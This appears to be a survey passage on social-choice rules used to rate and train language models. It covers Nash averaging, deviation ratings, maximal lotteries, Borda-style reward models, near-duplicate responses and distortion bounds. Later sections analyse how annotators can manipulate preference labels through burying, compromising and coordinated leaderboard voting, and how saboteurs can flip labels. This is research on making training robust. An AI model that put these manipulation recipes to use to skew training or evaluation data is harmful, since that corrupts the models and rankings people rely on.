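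Balduzzi and colleagues state that Nash averaging is invariant to redundant copies in general, but copies can change ratings when models tie exactly, because the method chooses the most even equilibrium. Suppose A and C tie, and a weaker model D loses to A by log-odds of 4.6 and to C by 1. A and C get equal weight, so D's rating is −2.8, the average of the two losses. If a copy of C is added, C and its copy together get two thirds of the weight, and D's rating rises to −2.2. Measured win rates seldom tie exactly, so the exception matters more for proofs than for leaderboards.

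*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by determining the ratings without selecting an equilibrium. The method uses a joint plan for all the players from which nobody gains, on average, by switching in advance to one fixed option. An option's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is always zero or negative. The plan is found by solving a series of linear programs. Each one makes the largest gain among the unrated options as small as possible, then fixes the ratings of the options that reach this limit. In the example with the tie, D's rating is −4.6 with or without the copy.

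Deviation ratings also work for games with more than two players, so one player can choose the prompts. This matters because anyone can submit many similar prompts that suit a favoured model. Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each picked a model, and a third picked a task and earned more when the two models' scores were further apart. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each strong on a different task, such as code generation or summarising. Elo put the same models in a strict order that depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained. Marris and colleagues also cite *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) as evidence that developers who optimise against game-theoretic ratings improve their models more broadly.

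Rules that ignore duplicates may need more data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods recover a known ranking from noisy comparisons. The study simulated eight agents on 50 tasks and also used results from 57 Atari games. The numbers below are average errors in identifying and ordering the top three agents over the first 10,000 comparisons, with zero meaning no error.

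| Method | Simulated agents | Atari agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

The simulated column uses the setting in which rankings mostly agree across tasks, and the Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every comparison. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is consistently reliable despite its known theoretical failures. Nash averaging did badly for a reason that doesn't apply to comparisons between responses. In this experiment, its opponent picked tasks and favoured those on which the agents scored worst, including some whose rankings were far from the true one. Maximal lotteries compare agents with one another, and their penalty was much smaller.

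The comparison can reverse on a particular prompt. In the example of the twenty annotators, the maximal lottery depends only on A's two majorities of 0.60, whereas the Borda ranking depends on A's lead of 0.017 over B. With 200 labels per pair, both majorities are correct in the sample more than 99 percent of the time, but A's Borda score is above B's only about 73 percent of the time.

### Near-duplicates

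To see what happens with near-duplicates, consider 101 annotators who rank three responses.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50 | a, b, c |
| 50 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

If the pool contains only b and c, c wins by 51 to 50. Suppose we add a, which all but one of the annotators rank next to b. Then a beats both b and c by 51 to 50 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so a near-duplicate of the losing response has displaced c. Adding annotators equally to the two large groups can make a and b arbitrarily close to perfect clones without changing the result.

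Delemazure uses these ballots to prove that every rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates fails independence of approximate clones, however close the clones are. Such rules include Ranked Pairs and the maximal lottery, which moves all its probability from c to a. The ballots therefore also prove Halpern and colleagues' unproved claim that arbitrarily close near-duplicates can affect a maximal lottery.

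This requirement may be too strict. Delemazure also tries a weaker one, under which removing at least one of the two near-clones must leave the outcome intact. With three candidates, Ranked Pairs meets this requirement whenever it produces a single winner. With four or more it can fail, again no matter how close the near-clones are. In one family of examples, scaled here to 1,300 voters, 99 percent (all but 13) rank a and b next to each other. Candidate a wins, but removing a makes d the winner, and removing b makes c the winner. Instant-runoff voting and Schulze's rule, the other classical clone-proof rules that Delemazure examines, fail in the same way.

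Failures like this happen only when there is a cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, any rule that elects it meets the weaker requirement, because at least one of the two near-clones is a loser and removing it doesn't change the winner. Delemazure cites studies of real elections in which most large electorates had a Condorcet winner. The same may not be true of annotators' preferences over chatbot responses, but a developer can check this from the margins.

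Delemazure's data on actual votes are more encouraging than the theorems. The most relevant data come from 2,581 small deliberations, each with five people ranking four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. Over a third of these deliberations contained at least one pair of perfect clones. The table gives the share of pairs for which the rule met the original, stricter requirement. Near-clones here are pairs separated by at least one voter but no more than a fifth of the voters.

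| Votes | Rule | Perfect clones | Near-clones | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberations | Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% |
| Deliberations | Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% |
| Scottish elections | Ranked Pairs | none found | 94% | 78% |
| Scottish elections | Borda | none found | 84% | 72% |

In a third dataset, from figure skating, both rules passed for every near-clone pair, mainly because most competitions had a clear winner. So overall, Ranked Pairs does better than Borda on near-clones wherever the two differ, but it still failed for 17 percent of near-clone pairs in the deliberations, compared with 29 percent for Borda. With only five voters, one dissenter is a fifth of the electorate, so these near-clones are not very close. The study did not test maximal lotteries or any other randomised rule on these votes.

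Under weighted maximum likelihood's continuity assumption, a close enough near-duplicate barely changes the rewards. For the 101 annotators, even the ordinary fitted rewards are within 0.03 of each other both before and after response a is added to the pool, so moderate tuning would leave the model close to where it began. By contrast, adding a moves the maximal lottery from one extreme to the other.

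That jump does users little harm. The old lottery chose c, which loses to a by a single vote in 101. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that if no entry in the payoff table changes by more than ε, a mixture that was unbeatable before the change loses by at most ε after it. The lottery can also jump between near-duplicates. If 50.1 percent of annotators prefer a new wording of c to the old one, and the two do equally well against everything else, the new wording takes all of c's 42 percent in the cycle and the old wording gets none, but users see almost the same answer. The instability is a bigger problem for engineers who compare training runs, because tiny changes in the data can produce very different policies.

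A drift penalty makes the jumps smaller. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a smoothed version of the equilibrium is more stable but no longer invariant to copies. The example with τ = 0.05 shows the same trade-off. The penalty steadied the policy, but it also let the starting model's extra weight on C lower A's share from 80 to 75 percent.

### How much average utility each rule can lose

Ignoring duplicates is worth little if the rule then picks responses that people value less. One way to compare rules is by distortion, which is the best available average utility divided by the average utility of what the rule chooses, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues work with pairwise comparisons, under the same assumptions about utilities and noise as the earlier bound on deliberate cloning, where a larger η means less noise. Define

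L = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Maximal lotteries provably have a distortion of L, and no rule can do better when each annotator contributes only one comparison. The proof of this limit uses a small minority that greatly values one response and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every win rate is exactly one half, so the labels give no information about which response is the valuable one.

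The proven upper bound for the Borda count is L². The extra factor of L comes from the proof. A win rate is a curved function of the difference in utility, and replacing the curve with straight lines loosens the bound by a factor of L. The Borda proof does this twice, once to compare the winner with the pool and once to compare the pool with the best response. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against every response, including the best one, so one comparison is enough.

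Alipour and Goyal later replaced L² with 2L, the bound given earlier for deliberate cloning. The results below are converted into the share of the best average utility that each rule guarantees.

| η | Maximal lottery | Borda, 2025 bound | Borda, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 46% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 10% |

The newer bound is stronger than the older one only when η is above about 3.8. At η = 1, the older bound guarantees the Borda winner 85 percent of the best average utility, compared with 46 percent under the newer one. For large η, Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's distortion can be close to η, about twice that of a maximal lottery, so the remaining gap is a real difference between the rules.

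Some of the lottery's advantage comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses only rounded majority margins has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large, compared with η/2 for the lottery. The bound applies to Ranked Pairs if it uses only rounded margins.

As before, duplicates can't weaken these bounds, but the results differ when drift from the starting model is limited. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of L relative to the best policy within the limit, while the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in η. The construction behind this second result floods the pool.

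Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. One annotator in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at zero, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at zero. Average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, and annotators prefer a to b at a rate of 0.73. However, b has a slightly higher win rate against c than a does (0.000245 compared with 0.000223) because of the few annotators who value it. If c fills almost the whole pool, b therefore gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, and the drift limit stops it from learning to, tuning selects b over a, whereas Nash learning would select a.

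With these numbers, c must be more than 10,000 times as common in the pool as a and b together, whether through sampling weight or copies. The exponential result applies to pools that differ greatly from what the starting model produces, so it doesn't predict what will happen with ordinary datasets. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pool comes from the starting model itself.

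### What the Borda score retains

Majority margins record how many annotators prefer A to B, but not where either response stands relative to the others. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, a standard requirement in voting theory, forbids a rule to use more than these A-versus-B preferences when it ranks the two. The economist Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025) that this is too strict, because it prevents a rule from taking into account how strongly voters feel. He would also let the ranking depend on how many candidates each voter places between A and B. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this relaxed condition together with some standard fairness conditions.

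Of the twenty annotators, twelve prefer A to B, and four of them place C between the two. Eight prefer B to A, and seven of them place C in between, which suggests that B's supporters feel more strongly. The Borda count gives one point for each preference and another for each response in between, so A's side gets 12 + 4 = 16 points and B's gets 8 + 7 = 15. A leads by one point, although its majority is 12 to 8.

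The same sum shows why duplicates distort the result. With a second copy of C, each annotator who placed C between A and B now has two responses there, so A's total becomes 12 + 8 = 20 and B's becomes 8 + 14 = 22. B overtakes A because the copy is counted as evidence of stronger preferences, although no annotator's preference has become stronger. The number of responses between A and B is informative only if those responses really differ, and even then it is at best a rough measure of strength, since it depends on which alternatives were in the pool.

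The Borda score also ranks every response. A maximal lottery gives both B and C zero probability, although 75 percent of annotators prefer B to C. Nash averaging doesn't separate them either, because both win 40 percent of their comparisons with A, the only response in the equilibrium. A developer who wants to filter training data, or to choose the best of several samples when A isn't among them, needs a ranking of the rest. Ranked Pairs gives an order but doesn't measure how far apart the responses are. A Borda-style reward model scores any text in one pass, without comparing it with other responses, and its scores can never form a cycle.

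Nash learning with a direct pairwise preference model is the better choice for training a single policy on a pool full of exact or nearly exact copies, as long as the developer accepts randomised answers where majorities form a cycle. A developer who needs scores, or who finds Maskin's argument convincing, has more reason to keep the Borda count and correct the pool for duplicates, so that the spacing between two responses reflects distinct alternatives.

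## What an annotator can gain by misreporting

Correcting the comparison pool settles which comparisons count, but the scores still depend on annotators reporting their true preferences. In the original pool with one copy of C, A leads B by 24 points to 23, although eight of the twenty annotators rank A last. Seven of those eight rank the responses B, C, A. They cannot help B further by misreporting, because they already give B two points and A none, the largest margin one ballot allows. The eighth ranks them C, B, A. C has 13 points and cannot win, so this annotator can rank B first instead and tie it with A at 24. If the developer breaks ties at random, B now wins half the time, which is a gain for this annotator, who prefers B to A.

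### Burying and compromising

Voting theorists call this move compromising, which means ranking an acceptable response above one's favourite because the favourite can't win. The other standard move is burying, in which an annotator whose favourite is in a close race with a strong rival ranks the rival below responses they like less.

Both moves work under the Borda count because each place on the ballot is worth one point more than the place below it. On a ballot with m responses, first and last place are m − 1 points apart. When an annotator honestly ranks a above b, a leads b by one point, plus one for each response between them. By misreporting, the annotator could add another point to that lead for each response ranked above both or below both. The annotators who rank B, C, A have no such response, which is why they had no move left. Under plurality voting, burying is pointless because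 places below first earn no points.

Members of the French Academy of Sciences, which used Borda's method for its own elections, soon learned to manipulate it. Borda replied that he had intended his scheme only for honest men.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking, then either one voter always decides the outcome or the rule is not strategyproof, meaning that for some set of preferences, a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

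The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible winners, and in that case nobody gains by lying under majority vote. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a voter could gain, or how much, because a single contrived case in which one voter gains is enough for a rule to count as manipulable.

Preference training doesn't fit the theorem exactly, since annotators supply pairwise labels and a tuned model produces a distribution over responses. But Gibbard extended the result to other kinds of ballot and to rules that use chance, though these have more exceptions, such as choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that even when a neural network learns the rule from data, it is still manipulable in principle if it picks winners deterministically, unless it always follows one voter or rules out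 most outcomes. They suggest measuring how often groups of limited size succeed in manipulating the rule, which is more informative than asking whether manipulation is possible at all.

### The argument for reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this to RLHF. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so results about the Borda count carry over. They cite a 1998 article by the philosopher Michael Dummett for one such result, that voters may have a reason to misreport. In their abstract, they call this incentive a key implication of the equivalence and warn that it makes RLHF vulnerable in deployment.

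The paper makes this argument in one sentence of its section on social choice, with no theorem about manipulation and no experiment with strategic annotators. An and Du overstate this when they write that the work formalises the incentive, since the work proves only the equivalence and takes the incentive from voting theory. The inference is sound where the equivalence holds exactly, but it doesn't show how much an annotator could gain or how many labels that would take.

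The paper's appendix usefully shows that a rule based only on win rates gives the same result if two annotators swap some of their labels, because the win rates don't change. The training objective therefore doesn't use individual ballots or require one person's labels to be consistent with each other. The appendix also proves that the Borda count is the only rule based on points for rank that a developer can compute from win rates alone. A developer who wanted a points rule less vulnerable to burying, such as plurality, would have to collect first choices or full rankings.

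Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue more generally that RLHF differs from voting in ways that affect how results from social choice theory apply to it. An and Du single out two of these differences. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless related responses, and the model may change while annotators are still labelling its output. Both differences make the outcome harder for an annotator to predict.

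### How duplicates strengthen burying

With a second copy of C in the pool, B wins by 38 points to 36. The eight annotators who rank A, B, C now have a reason to misreport, and each could do so by placing B below both copies. The table counts pairwise wins, with half a point for each copy when the two copies tie.

| Annotators who bury B | A | B | Each copy of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 | 23 | B |
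| One | 36 | 36 | 24 | A and B tie |
| Two | 36 | 34 | 25 | A |
| All eight | 36 | 22 | 31 | A |

Two annotators are enough because each takes two wins from B, one for each copy. Without the duplicate, each could take only one. The annotator who ranks C first can respond by moving B above both copies, which restores a tie at 36. But a third member of the group can then bury B as well. The seven who rank B first still cannot respond.

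Adding more copies of C helps B when labels are honest, but it also increases the effect of each lie. With k copies, B leads A by 3k − 4 points, and each annotator who buries B reduces that lead by k. Two such annotators are enough to put A ahead when there are three copies, and three are enough for any larger number. Three false ballots reduce B's wins over C from 15 to 12, the same number as A has, so further copies no longer favour B.

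Duplicates can even let a small group overturn a large majority. Consider the college-admissions chatbot that Siththaranjan and colleagues use as an example, and suppose that it has three possible answers. G mentions the Pell Grant, S is a standard answer without it, and V is so vague that everyone ranks it last. A share g of annotators prefers G to S, and the rest prefer S. If the first group buries S below V while everyone else labels honestly, G overtakes S once the number of copies of V exceeds

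1/g − 2.

If low-income students make up 20 percent of the annotators, G and S tie with three copies of V, and G wins with four. In general, when G and S are equally common, G wins only if V fills more than 1 − 2g of the pool. If one poor answer filled 80 percent of the pool, as the river did among metaphors about time, a group of just over 10 percent of the annotators could make G win. Correcting for duplicates therefore limits burying too, because if the developer gave the three answers equal weight, the group would need more than a third of the annotators.

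In this example, the lie arguably improves the result. The students care a great deal about the grant, and the Borda score can't measure how much they care, so they show it by misreporting. But a group that cares very little could submit the same labels and get the same result. The lie also works only if the majority stays honest, because S wins again if the majority falsely ranks G low in return.

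### Lying on one pair at a time

Most annotators never submit a ranking. They see two responses and choose one, so the question is which choices are worth falsifying.

An annotator who prefers a to b gains nothing by lying when the two appear together, because choosing b would lower a's score and raise b's. But when b appears with a third response, c, the annotator can help a by falsely choosing c, which lowers b's score without changing a's. Lying about two responses that have no chance of winning doesn't help a.

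Suppose that the pool has m equally weighted responses and each pair has M labels. The score of b is an average of m win rates, including the tie with itself, and each of the other rates is an average of M labels. Changing one label from b to c therefore lowers b's score by

1/(mM)

and raises c's by the same amount. To overturn a lead of Δ, a group needs more than Δ · m · M lies.

In the pool with two copies of C, B leads by 0.025. With 1,000 labels for each of the six pairs, just over 100 false labels would put A ahead, which is less than 2 percent of the total. If the twenty annotators share the work equally, the eight who rank A, B, C supply 800 labels on the two pairs that compare B with a copy of C. They would have to falsify about an eighth of those.

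The number of false labels a group needs grows in proportion to M, so the share it must falsify stays the same as more labels are collected. Fleisig and colleagues found roughly the same pattern when they varied the size of a leaderboard dataset. The number of manipulated votes needed to move a model up grew about linearly with the total number of votes. Collecting more data therefore protects against a fixed number of dishonest annotators, but not against a fixed fraction of the workforce.

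Their simple recipe for manipulating a leaderboard follows the same logic. The manipulator votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models. They also note that a manipulator can skip comparisons that don't involve the target. In the example, suppose four of the eight annotators decline to compare B with either copy of C, and the developer averages the remaining labels. B's win rate against C then falls from 0.75 to 0.69, which puts A ahead. None of the four has given a false label, so checking labels against stated preferences would not reveal the manipulation.

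When responses have unequal weights, one lie on the pair b and c lowers b's score by D(c)/n, where D(c) is c's share of the pool and n is the number of labels on that pair. Reweighting can therefore increase the effect of a lie. Under nearest-share weighting, a lone unusual response can get a quarter of the weight. If it has only 100 comparisons with b, each lie on that pair lowers b's score by 0.0025, ten times as much as in the example above. A developer who raises the weight of a rare response should also collect more labels on it.

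Lies can also make duplicates harder to find, because they distort the win rates that an auditor compares. If the group puts all its lies on one copy of C, B's win rate against that copy falls to about 0.65 and stays at 0.75 against the other. With 1,000 labels on each pair, that gap is about five times its standard error, so an auditor would probably conclude that the copies are different answers. If the group spreads its lies evenly, both rates fall to about 0.70 and the copies still match. Two texts with the same content and different win rates are therefore worth checking, but matching rates don't show that the labels are honest.

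### What limits a strategic annotator

The calculations above assume that the group knows which response to bury and sees it often enough, but in most labelling work the platform assigns the pairs. If all pairs are equally common in a pool of ten responses, 9 of the 45 pairs include b, and one of those compares it with a. A lie would help on the other 8, or about 18 percent of the labels. If a language model writes new responses for every comparison, b does not appear again. The annotator can then only target a type of response, for instance by rejecting every answer that recommends seeing a doctor unless the alternative does too.

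Annotators also seldom know how everyone else is labelling. Falsely ranking b below c is useful if b is a's closest rival, but it can make c win if the annotator has misjudged how the others are labelling. Suppose the annotator values a at 1, b at 0.5 and c at 0, and considers one lie that moves a label from b to c.

| Close race that the lie decides | Effect of the lie | Change in value | Relative chance of deciding it |
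|---|---|---|---|
| b just ahead of a | a wins instead of b | +0.5 | 1 |
| a just ahead of c | c wins instead of a | −1 | 1 |
| b just ahead of c | c wins instead of b | −0.5 | 2 |

The last race counts double because the lie lowers b and raises c, so it closes a gap twice as wide. If the three close races are equally likely, the losses total 2 and the gain is 0.5, so the annotator does better by reporting honestly. Honesty is still better with other values, as long as the annotator prefers b to c. With the values in the table, lying helps the annotator only if a close race between a and b is more than twice as likely as the other two combined.

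An annotator could still learn which candidates are ahead, either from the standings on a public leaderboard or, after labelling for several rounds, from the answers the current model tends to give. Leaderboard voters aren't shown the models' names, so Fleisig and colleagues treat identifying the models as a necessary step in strategic voting. An annotator who cares about what a response says can skip that step, because the text is on the screen.

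The reward model changes the effect of a lie as well, because it generalises from each label to other responses. Halpern and colleagues don't work out what this does to a lie, but a simple case gives an idea. Take a reward that is a linear function of an embedding of length 1, and write k(y, z) for the cosine similarity of two responses. One small training step on the label "c beats b" changes a's reward lead over b in proportion to

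1 − k(a, b) + k(a, c) − k(b, c).

If a and b are equally similar to c and have nothing in common with each other, a lie about b has its full effect on a's lead over b. If the similarity between a and b is 0.9, the lie has only a tenth of that effect, because it lowers a along with b. An annotator therefore gains little by misreporting a response that closely resembles their favourite. The lie also lowers other responses similar to b, including ones that no annotator has labelled. Parameter sharing thus makes it harder to target one response and easier to turn a model against a recognisable style or viewpoint.

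A lie can also change the tuned model's behaviour without changing which response scores best. In the pool with two copies of C, tuning at β = 50 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 200. Fifty lies leave B in the lead but cut that factor to about 14. With a stronger drift penalty (smaller β), the same kind of lie can leave the annotators worse off. Suppose the starting model produces the four responses equally often, and the eight annotators value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 10, one hundred lies raise the average value they place on the tuned model's answers from 0.63 to 0.75. At β = 1, the same lies lower it from 0.498 to 0.488, because the tuned model still produces C about a third of the time and the lies raise C's probability more than A's.

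If the procedure replaces the labels on each pair with the majority verdict, a lie has no effect unless it flips a majority. In the example, A beats B and both copies of C by 12 to 8. The eight people who prefer B or C to A already label against A in every comparison, so nobody can gain by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that someone could gain under some other set of preferences, unless the procedure fails to meet one of the theorem's conditions.

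These gains matter only to an annotator who cares what the model does after training. Many paid annotators probably don't care enough to risk losing the work. An and Du include red-teamers, who probe a model for failures, and ordinary users among the people who might want to steer it. User feedback is the more worrying case, because users go on to use the trained model and a group of them can agree on what feedback to give.

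### When both sides bury

Annotators are most tempted to bury a rival response when the race is close, and then both sides are tempted. Suppose ten annotators prefer X, Y, Z in that order and ten prefer Y, X, Z. If they all report honestly, X and Y get 30 points each and Z gets none. If both groups bury their rival, they report X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X, and all three responses get 20 points, even though every annotator considers Z the worst.

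| | Y's supporters are honest | Y's supporters bury X |
|---|---|---|
| **X's supporters are honest** | X and Y tie | Y wins |
| **X's supporters bury Y** | X wins | X, Y and Z tie |

Suppose each camp values its favourite at 1, its rival at u and Z at 0, and the developer breaks ties at random. Honest labelling gives each camp (1 + u)/2 on average, while mutual burying gives (1 + u)/3, a third less. But if u is below one half, each camp does better by burying whatever the other does, so both bury and end up worse off than if both had been honest. If u is above one half, a camp that expects to be buried does better by staying honest and accepting its rival, because the risk of getting Z is too great.

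One sincere supporter of Z can turn the tie into a defeat for both camps. If a twenty-first annotator ranks Z, X, Y, mutual burying gives Z 22 points, X 21 and Y 20, whereas Z would get 2 points if everyone ranked honestly. Z can win even if some annotators in each camp don't bury their rival. If 10 percent of all annotators sincerely prefer Z and split evenly on their second choice, Z wins once 89 percent of each camp buries its rival. If 20 percent prefer Z, more than 75 percent is enough.

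Every pair in the twenty-annotator example now splits evenly, so the reward model gives all three answers equal rewards rather than breaking the tie, and tuning leaves the starting model unchanged. If the starting model gave answer Z a third of the time, the tuned model will too. Honest labels would have nearly eliminated Z, since all twenty annotators preferred both alternatives to it.

Adding copies of Z doesn't break a tie in which every pair splits evenly. But when one side is larger, copies increase what both sides can gain by misreporting, because each false ballot takes a win from the rival for every copy.

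### Misreporting, error and sabotage

Strategic misreporting is only one of several reasons for a wrong label, and the others affect a Borda-style target differently. An annotator may misread a response or simply press the wrong button. Suppose this happens at the same rate ε on every pair. Each score then becomes

s′(y) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · s(y).

If ε is below one half, the gaps shrink but the ranking doesn't change. In the pool with two copies of C, flipping 101 of the 6,000 labels at random would reduce B's expected lead from 0.025 to about 0.024. If someone instead chose which 101 labels to flip in order to hurt B, A would take the lead. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how easily an annotator can manipulate a ranking.

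Annotators who click at random have much the same effect as error, since they pull every win rate towards one half. Those who always pick the response on the left have this effect too, provided the platform randomises the positions. With few labels, the extra noise makes close rankings less reliable, but it doesn't favour a particular response. Some mistakes do favour certain responses, for example when hurried annotators take length for quality, and that bias can unintentionally reverse a ranking.

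A saboteur wants the training to go wrong. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise separates strategic labelling from research on adversarial corruption, some of which studies attackers who flip a fraction of the labels. In the example, if one of the eight annotators who rank A, B, C sabotages the training by reversing every label, A loses three points and B loses one, so B's lead grows from two points to four. Someone trying to get A chosen would never do that, because it means lying about A itself. But a saboteur who wants the model to adopt one particular response has good reason to tell the same lies as a strategic annotator, and then their labels look alike.

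Disobeying the labelling guidelines is different from misreporting a preference. An annotator who is told to reward accuracy but chooses the friendlier answer because they like it better has ignored the instructions, but has reported their preference truthfully. A developer may want to exclude both kinds of label, but training annotators on the guidelines will only help with disobedience.

A strategic label may also be indistinguishable from an honest one. When one of the eight annotators buries B, they report the ranking A, C, B, which four of the twenty sincerely hold. To tell the strategic annotator from those four, a developer would need evidence beyond the ballots, such as how each annotator labelled similar responses when A was not in contention.

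## Evidence on how much influence a few voters or annotators have

A false label can look the same as an honest one, so researchers have studied how often voters could change a result by misreporting more than whether they do. Under the Borda count, a large enough group could change the winner by misreporting in roughly half of elections with three candidates and about nine in ten with six.

### How often a group could change the winner

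Those figures come from simulated elections in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013). The simulations covered eight voting rules and drew voters' preferences from three sources. In the spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on one or more political issues, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. In the "impartial culture" model, each voter's liking for each candidate is an independent random number. The third source is 21,474 responses to American National Election Studies surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. For each election, Green-Armytage found the winner under honest voting and checked whether the voters who preferred some other candidate could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

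The table gives the share of elections in which they could. The spatial figures are for 99 voters and four issues.

| Rule | Winner | Surveys, 3 candidates | Surveys, 6 candidates | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most points for rank | 55.3% | 92.1% | 44.9% | 90.9% |
| Range | Highest total rating | 58.7% | 92.8% | 46.9% | 91.7% |
| Approval | Most approvals | 57.8% | 88.2% | 47.2% | 85.1% |
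| Coombs | Last one left after repeatedly removing whoever has the most last places | 65.7% | 98.5% | 39.7% | 90.7% |
| Plurality | Most first places | 28.9% | 69.6% | 21.2% | 73.6% |
| Minimax | Mildest worst defeat, head to head | 28.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% | 48.6% |
| Two-round runoff | Winner of a second vote between the top two | 3.0% | 27.6% | 3.2% | 35.8% |
| Instant runoff | Last one left after repeatedly removing whoever has the fewest first places | 3.1% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 18.5% |

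Borda is among the voting rules most vulnerable to strategic voting, but it isn't clearly the worst. In the impartial culture model, where each voter's ranking is random, a group could change the Borda winner in 99 percent of elections with three candidates and 99 voters. Random preferences make this almost inevitable, because the number of dissatisfied voters grows in proportion to the electorate, while the winner's lead grows only with its square root. Annotators agree with one another more than voters in this model do, so the surveys are a better guide.

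In 92 percent of the vulnerable Borda elections in the spatial model, and 99 percent of those in the surveys, the group could succeed simply by having every member rank its candidate first and the honest winner last. This strategy worked almost every time in spatial elections with twenty candidates.

However, Green-Armytage put no limit on the size of the group. An election counts as vulnerable whether changing the result takes two voters or forty, and the group can include everyone who prefers the other candidate. The percentages therefore describe what a well-organised opposition could do, and are weak evidence of what a handful of people could do alone.

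Borda is especially vulnerable to strategic entry, where a candidate who can't win joins the race to change who does. Green-Armytage started with two candidates in the race and a number of outsiders. A single outsider could enter, lose and still change the winner to one they preferred in 1.5 percent of Borda elections. With 35 outsiders, at least one could do this in 13.9 percent of elections under Borda, 7.1 percent under Coombs, 3.0 percent under plurality and at most 1 percent under minimax and the two runoff rules.

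These entrants had random positions, whereas someone adding paraphrases to a comparison pool can choose which response to copy and how many times. The 13.9 percent figure is therefore closer to a measure of accidental interference. It probably underestimates even that, because it excludes cases in which a losing entrant changes the winner to one it likes less.

### What a single voter can do

Rules are harder to rank by manipulability when only one voter may lie. Teplova and Ianovski, in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, call one rule more manipulable than another if a lone voter can manipulate it in every election where a lone voter can manipulate the other. They compare versions of approval voting in which each voter approves exactly k candidates and, separately, versions of Borda that give points only to each voter's top k. Despite the title, they don't compare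 Borda with approval voting.

No two of the approval rules could be ordered by manipulability. The Borda rules could be ordered only with two voters, and that order excluded the full Borda count. The Borda family includes plurality (k = 1), so there must be elections in which a single voter can manipulate plurality but not Borda. One construction gives an example with five voters and ties broken alphabetically.

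| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 1 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Under plurality, A and B tie with two votes each and A wins the tie-break, so the voter who ranks C first can do better by voting for B. Under Borda, B has 7 points, A has 5 and C has 3, and no single voter can gain by lying. But the two voters who rank A first can gain by acting together. If both move B to last place, all three candidates have 5 points and A wins the tie-break.

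### Why computational hardness gives little protection

It can still be hard for a group to work out how to vote under the Borda count. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) studies whether a group that knows everyone else's votes can elect a chosen candidate. A computer can answer this quickly for one manipulator. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for two, as Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger also did that year.

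The hard part is dividing the points that the manipulators must give to rivals. Both manipulators rank their candidate first, but each must also rank the other candidates, and no rival may receive enough points to overtake. If the rivals' scores leave no slack, the two rankings together must give each rival exactly as many points as it can receive without overtaking.

Davies and colleagues cite a proof that a simple method, in which each manipulator in turn ranks the rivals in reverse order of their current scores, never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. A group can therefore avoid the hard computation by recruiting one more member. Their own fast method found the minimum in 32,070 of 32,502 random elections with between 4 and 128 candidates, and did at least as well when voters' preferences were correlated. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020)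 cites a proof that the two-manipulator problem becomes tractable when preferences nearly follow a single left-to-right scale.

In one example by Davies and colleagues, two honest voters rank four candidates, and both put the fourth candidate last. Two manipulators can vote so that every candidate finishes with 6 points, which puts the fourth candidate in a tie for first place.

Annotators who label pairs avoid this problem because their labels don't have to form a consistent ranking. If each pair has the same number of labels, the group's task is equivalent to working out whether a baseball team can still finish top of its league given the games left. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this quickly, even for large leagues.

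### Borda-type elections in Kiribati and Nauru

Kiribati and Nauru show how people behave under Borda-type voting when they care about the result. Until 2002, members of Kiribati's parliament used a Borda count to choose the nominees for president. Nauru has elected its parliament since 1971 by a method that Desmond Dowdall, its Secretary for Justice, devised. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* calls it a "reinvented Borda Count". A candidate gets one point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on.

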